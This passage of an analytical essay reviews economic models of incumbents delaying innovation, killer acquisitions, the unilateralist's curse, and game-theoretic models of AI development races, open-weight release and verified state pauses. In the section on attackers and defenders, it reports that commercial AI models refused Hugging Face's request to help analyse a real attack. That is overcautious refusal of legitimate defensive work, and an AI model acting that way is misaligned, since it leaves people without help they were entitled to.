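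The main analysis covers the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. Igami wanted to separate three influences on the incumbents. First, new drives would take sales from their old ones (*cannibalisation*), which produces Arrow's replacement effect. Second, moving early might discourage rivals. Third, incumbents might find it cheaper or more expensive than entrants to start making the new drives.

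The estimation had three steps:

- Igami used prices and sales to estimate how willing buyers were to switch between the two sizes, and therefore how much a new drive would reduce sales of the old one.
- He inferred production costs by assuming that each firm chose the output that maximised its profit. This allowed him to calculate what every type of firm would earn with any number of competitors.
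- He modelled each firm's yearly choice to leave, carry on or adopt the new drive, and looked for the one-off adoption costs that best explained what firms actually did.

Incumbents had lower adoption costs than entrants, 1.99 versus 4.60 in the model's units. Most of the entrants' figure may be the cost of entering the industry at all, since a firm could recover about 4.00 by leaving. Even so, the result does not fit the common belief that incumbents were slow because the change was harder for them.

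Igami then simulated the industry with each influence removed in turn. In the draft, the share of firms that had adopted averaged about 10 percentage points higher among entrants than among incumbents. Removing cannibalisation cut this gap to about 5 points. Removing either of the other influences widened it, to 16 points in one case and 52 in the other, because both had been pushing incumbents to adopt sooner. The published version attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalisation. The other two influences do not explain the rest, since they narrowed the gap.

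In the simulations, the incentive to move first can also be short-lived. An incumbent's estimated chance of adopting in a given year rose to 37% around 1988, just before demand took off, then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, so another producer could expect little profit. Some incumbents that waited still survived. Of the seven incumbents making both sizes at the peak, four remained in 1998, compared with three of ten entrants.

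The estimates depend on strong assumptions. Igami assumed that firms could predict demand and costs perfectly, so an incumbent that misjudged the market would look like one protecting its old sales. The draft lacks standard errors for the adoption costs, so it is hard to tell how precise those estimates are. Although the sample includes obscure firms, researchers chose the industry partly because it is famous for its rapid turnover.

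The public did not have to wait the extra two years that incumbents took, because entrants were already selling the new drives. Igami's study therefore supports Arrow's explanation of why incumbents wait, and also shows that many can wait at once without keeping the product off the market.

Broader evidence is less clear. Gilbert's review of earlier studies found modest support for the idea that large firms profit more from cheaper production methods, because they can apply the savings to more output. It found little evidence that monopolies are better at introducing new products, and some evidence that competition helps. But Gilbert warned that most of the studies did not account for conditions that are decisive in theory, such as whether an innovator could exclude imitators.

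### Buying a rival's project to close it

An incumbent that can't outpace a rival may be able to buy it. Suppose a small drug company needs to spend another 3 to finish a drug that would earn it 4 in a market shared with an incumbent. The small company would make a profit of 1, while the incumbent's earnings would fall from 10 to 4. The incumbent would pay up to 6 to prevent this, and the small company would accept anything above 1.

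If the incumbent buys the drug, finishing it would cost 3 and raise the incumbent's earnings only from 10 to 12, so abandoning it is more profitable. The small company would have brought the drug to patients if it had stayed independent, but because of the replacement effect, the incumbent benefits only from removing a competitive threat. Economists call such a purchase a *killer acquisition*. Salant's argument about transferable rights has a less favorable consequence here, because an efficient entrant may win the race and then sell the result to a firm that doesn't want to use it.

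Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied this practice among drug firms in work that Norbäck and Persson cite. Many drug projects fail for medical reasons, whoever owns them, so a count of closed projects would exaggerate the problem. A comparison between purchased projects that would have competed with the buyer's own drugs and purchased projects that would not is more informative. If the two groups are otherwise similar and the competing projects close more often, the difference suggests how many closures protected existing sales.

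Even then, buyers may have better reasons to close overlapping projects. A company that already sells a drug for the same disease may recognise a weak candidate sooner, or may combine two research teams and keep the stronger project.

### How often shelving succeeds

A company that buys a project and closes it may still fail to suppress the technology. Another company may release a comparable drug a year later, and then patients have waited an extra year and the buyer has gotten very little for its money. To calculate how often suppression succeeds, researchers would need to follow every shelved product, including those that never became public, and check when an adequate substitute appeared.

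Igami's estimates and a comparison of closed drug projects don't provide that rate. Igami's hard disk study measures how long incumbents waited in an industry where nobody could stop entrants. Drug acquisitions show how an incumbent can remove one rival, but it would have to keep buying if others were working on the same treatment. In the example above, the incumbent can afford to pay 6 in total. If three companies have similar drugs and each asks for 3, buying them all costs 9, and the incumbent is better off letting them compete.

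## What one actor's restraint achieves in models of races

The economic models of incumbents and entrants include only the firms' own gains and losses. If a technology could harm everyone, a developer may hold back to protect the public, and the value of its restraint depends on how much harm it prevents when others can still go ahead. Game theorists have modelled this situation for well-meaning individuals, competing laboratories and rival states.

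### The unilateralist's curse

The problem remains even when every actor means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group of actors who care only about the common good, any of whom could take a step that affects everyone. If each follows its own judgement, someone takes the step more often than would be best.

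Suppose that releasing a technology would do more harm than good, and that each actor able to release it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. With N actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9^N, so the chance that somebody releases is 10% with one actor, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Larger groups do worse because the most optimistic member decides the outcome. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

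One careful actor makes little difference in a large group. If one of ten actors decides never to release, the chance of a release falls only from 65% to 61%. With five actors, it falls from 41% to 34%.

These figures assume that the actors make mistakes independently. If they all read the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, the chance would stay at 10% however many actors there were. The GPT-2 case was somewhere in between, since most of the groups that replicated the model held back and one released it, though it is less clear that this release was a mistake.

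Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which discourages actors from going ahead alone. *Unilateralist's curse*, an online reference page, lists three ways to apply it: a group can adopt a decision procedure, its members can consult one another before acting, or they can defer to what the others believe or do.

An actor can also correct for the curse privately by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect all agents. To keep the total risk of a mistaken release at 10%, each of ten actors would have to reduce its own risk to about 1%. But this correction works well only if most of the others make it too.

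The same arithmetic applies to blocking good releases. Suppose a release would be beneficial and each of ten actors has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it. If all ten must agree to the release, they will block it 65% of the time. A majority vote protects against both harmful releases and blocked good ones, because a majority of five such actors would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But the losing side must obey the vote, so it is a rule that binds all the actors.

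Another forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone and reports that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not back up their principle. AT&T's answering machine supports this objection, because the managers who held it back were wrong about the harm it would do. Past successes are weaker evidence about technologies where a single mistake could be irreversible.

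### Racing to the Precipice

Developers usually want to win as well as do good. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build a transformative AI and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe it as the first formal model of this race to the bottom. They report that competition leads the teams to neglect safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. They also infer from the model that a pause is harder to sustain with more competitors.

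Knowing a rival's position can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 10 and 9, each spends 3 on precautions, and the team with more left over wins. The stronger team leads 7 to 6. If the weaker team knows this, it knows that cutting its precautions to just under 2 would put it ahead, and the stronger team then has a reason to cut its own. If neither team knows the other's position, the same cut adds a definite danger for an uncertain benefit. With more teams, someone is more likely to be close behind the leader, so a small cut is more likely to change the winner.

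The rumour about Anthropic that reportedly prompted ChatGPT's launch may have had a similar effect, and it could have made OpenAI hurry whether or not it was accurate. Outside inspectors could therefore make a race worse by revealing how close each company was to a new model, even if publishing the companies' safety failures would help.

### Three laboratories and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much one laboratory can achieve when its rivals respond. Its model follows three equal laboratories from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to use for making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

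In Gan's model, laboratories that race each spend 50% on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Going more slowly gives safety research more time, and a year of that research reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slower progress also means more months of exposure at each stage, but in Gan's main case the added safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

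A laboratory's payoff is the product of three things:

- The chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe, which would destroy the value of all three.
- A discount of 0.25% for each month the laboratory takes to finish.
- The value of the company plus its expected share of a commercial prize, which is worth three times as much as the company.

Finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of the prize but does not guarantee it. A laboratory that finishes a year before two equally fast rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one-third if all three finish together.

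Suppose one laboratory considers waiting another month. It would lose 0.25% of its payoff to the discount and 2.5% to worse odds of winning, or 2.75% in total. Waiting would reduce only its own third of the danger, so it will wait only if a month's delay by all three laboratories would reduce their total danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan measures this danger as a *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly risks, so an 8.3% reduction is not the same as a drop of 8.3 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe.

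If a common rule makes all three laboratories wait, nobody's odds of winning change and the laboratories take the whole reduction in danger into account. Waiting another month is then worthwhile if it reduces the danger by just 0.25%. The rule that is best for the three laboratories together cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power. They finish in 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 6%.

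Gan also calculates what happens if one laboratory adopts a lower share and the other two choose their best response. The paper does not give the rivals' new finishing dates, but its equation 7 makes it possible to calculate them. If x is the percentage of computing power spent on capability research, the time in months is:

12 × log₂[1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)]

For x = 35, the square root is about 1.195 and the expression in square brackets is about 3.185, which gives 20.1 months. The table combines Gan's results with finishing dates calculated this way.

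| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Rivals finish (calculated) | All finish under a common rule (calculated) | Risk with one restrained | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 69 months | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 33 months | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 28 months | 68% | 52% |

When one laboratory nearly stops, the technology arrives about two months later, compared with 51 months later under the common rule. That laboratory's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

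Restraint does more for safety than for timing here because the restrained laboratory stops adding its third of the danger. Under Gan's hazard formula, the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if both rivals had stayed at 50%, so their slower research accounts for only about 4 points of the 18-point drop. But the restrained laboratory's chance of winning the prize falls from one-third to about 1%.

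### When rivals speed up

Rivals could also respond by going faster. When one of three laboratories slows, the other two compete mainly with each other, and a small lead changes the odds more in a close contest between two than in a contest among three. This gives them a reason to speed up, although each is also more likely to win and therefore has more to lose from a catastrophe.

Rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of the company's value, because the fear of losing it is then stronger, and speed up if it is small. For small changes in speed, the dividing line is a prize worth N × (N − 2) times the rest of the company's value, where N is the number of laboratories. This is three times with three laboratories and eight times with four.

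Gan's main case is exactly on the dividing line for three laboratories, so if one slows down slightly, the others barely respond. They do slow down if it slows down a lot.

All these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the laboratories would spend 50% on capability research. The model therefore assumes a fast race rather than predicting one. If the full-speed risk is 25%, a racing laboratory will wait another month for a hazard reduction of only 1.7%. Gan also leaves out income from customers and holds each laboratory's research share constant, whereas a real company could start cautiously and accelerate when a rival came close.

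Safety rules alone help less than a limit on speed. If every laboratory must spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories respond by spending the rest on capability research. If they must also follow a common limit on speed, the risk falls to 4%. The White House accord contains no such limit, and Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race.

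Universal publication could slow the race without a limit. If every laboratory immediately shared all its findings about capability, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Google's papers on Meena and LaMDA did not have this effect because Google published only some of its findings and its rivals kept some of theirs private. Gan acknowledges that published work would reach foreign competitors.

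### Attackers and defenders

Commey models a developer that already has a dangerous AI model and must decide who gets it. While the developer withholds the model, attackers and defenders look for substitutes. In the baseline, well-resourced attackers usually succeed sooner, and Commey attributes differences in timing to effort. A group searches harder if it values access more, needs fewer resources to search or is better at getting around restrictions.

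Commey compares the two groups by adding up the time each expects to spend with a substitute, giving less weight to later years. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ and the discount rate is ρ, the total is λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)]. With the baseline rates of 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, and a discount rate of 35% a year, attackers get about 2.09 weighted years and defenders about 1.90. Whatever the discount rate, withholding the model favours the group that finds substitutes faster.

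Release most helps whoever would otherwise still be waiting for a substitute. After a year, an attacker has a 39% chance of not having found one, and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model were equally useful to both, immediate release would therefore help defenders more at that point.

Release could still make the public worse off:

- The model may be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but get five times as much use from the model. Release still adds more to the attackers' abilities after a year.
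- Casual attackers may have no other route to such a model, so they gain almost its full value. Built-in safeguards can deter some of them even though experts can remove them.
- The developer cannot recall published weights if the harm turns out to be worse than expected.

In Commey's baseline, the best policy gives selected defenders access for 1.72 years and then publishes the weights with safeguards. Immediate publication with safeguards ranks a close second, followed by permanent restriction and then publication with few safeguards. The ranking depends on assumed costs and benefits. Commey tested 2,048 other combinations of these assumptions, and permanent restriction was best in 18% of them. That share is not the probability that restriction is right. It fell to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32% with a wider one.

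By Commey's formula, a selected defender in the baseline has about a 72% chance of deploying protection before an attacker finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start gives the defender only an 11% chance, and extending it indefinitely barely improves those odds. Anthropic's partners faced this difficulty in 2026, when they found flaws much faster than software projects could repair them.

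Restrictions can also slow defenders who already have access. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company asked commercial AI models to help analyse it, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. Commey cautions that one incident does not show how often this happens.

### When states would choose to pause

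Roussel and colleagues apply a similar calculation to two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in almost every economically relevant field. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so it moves more slowly but can still win. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system and both states suffer a catastrophe.

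In the model, a safe victory is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth less, and nothing in the harshest version. A catastrophe has a cost C, which can be greater than the benefit of winning, a possibility that *Racing to the Precipice* did not allow for.

The table uses their formulas to calculate how high C must be before two equally capable states prefer to pause.

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
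|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low technical uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, higher uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, low uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the harshest case, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these values, each wants to do what the other does, so they could either both race or both pause. A pause can last even if the states don't care about each other, but only if each trusts the other to keep it.

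The result is different if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice, C is 3, and the other conditions match the first row. The leader prefers to pause even if the other state races, and the other state prefers to race even if the leader pauses. By the same formulas, pausing alone reduces the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, because the probable winner is now careful. If the states were equal and one paused alone, its rival would probably win, and the risk would fall only to about 12%.

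The preprint has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The mathematics supports the claim that states would pause if they feared a catastrophe enough. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, citing opinion polls, warnings by researchers and government summits. But a government can sign a declaration about risk without giving up much, so its signature does not show that it would give up a lead.

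### What a mutual pause would need

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper by Gan (2026), examines how two states could verify a pause. Each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond. A state that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. Each would therefore prefer a mutual pause to a race, but would cheat if it expected to succeed.

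The follower in Gan's example is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Most of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. This gives the leader time to discover the cheating and restart its own work.

Monitoring can deter cheating without being nearly certain to detect it. A 32% chance of discovery within 12 months is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because the expected payoff from cheating would then be 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. A state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that found this unacceptable would have to pay for more monitoring.

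Gan cites Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, as an example of what monitoring might involve. Each state would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited facilities and would have to make their research transparent.

The agreement becomes harder to enforce over time even if everyone obeys it. Both states continue to acquire chips during the pause, so a state that starts cheating later can catch up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the beginning to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, cooperation needs at least 6.9 months of warning, so states would keep renewing the agreement only until about month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until about month 32. If it costs twice as much, the states never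 agree.

Requiring both states to do the same safety research would extend the agreement to about month 25, because a safer pause is worth more to them. An agreement between equal rivals would end sooner, and it could not start at the baseline cost if a six-month lead were enough to dominate the other state. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates are not predictions about an agreement between the United States and China.

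### Why the models disagree

The models make different assumptions about who creates the danger and how others react.

| Model | What the actors want | Response to one actor's restraint | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues | The common good | None | Anyone who releases |
| Gan, three laboratories | Profit and survival | Slow down or speed up | Every laboratory |
| Commey | Access to the model | Attackers and defenders look for substitutes | Attackers who obtain it |
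| Roussel and colleagues | Power and survival | Race or pause | The winner, if it raced |
| Gan, two states | Power and survival | The follower keeps advancing without an agreement | Both states |

A model's assumptions can matter more than the number of competitors. In Gan's model of two states, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the risk to 29%, compared with 27% if both states pause. The leader's pause achieves more than one laboratory's restraint does in the model of three laboratories because the leading state has a year to spare, while none of the laboratories has a lead.

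The comparison also assumes that the first state to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. A mutual pause can also continue after the leader's spare year has run out. If the first finisher ends the danger, a mutual pause of 36 months reduces the risk to 2.3%.

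None of the models includes developers that wait out of respect for another's example, as several did with GPT-2, or staff who take their knowledge elsewhere, as the creators of Google's chatbot did. If a restrained laboratory's researchers joined its rivals, those rivals would create some of the danger the laboratory had stopped creating.
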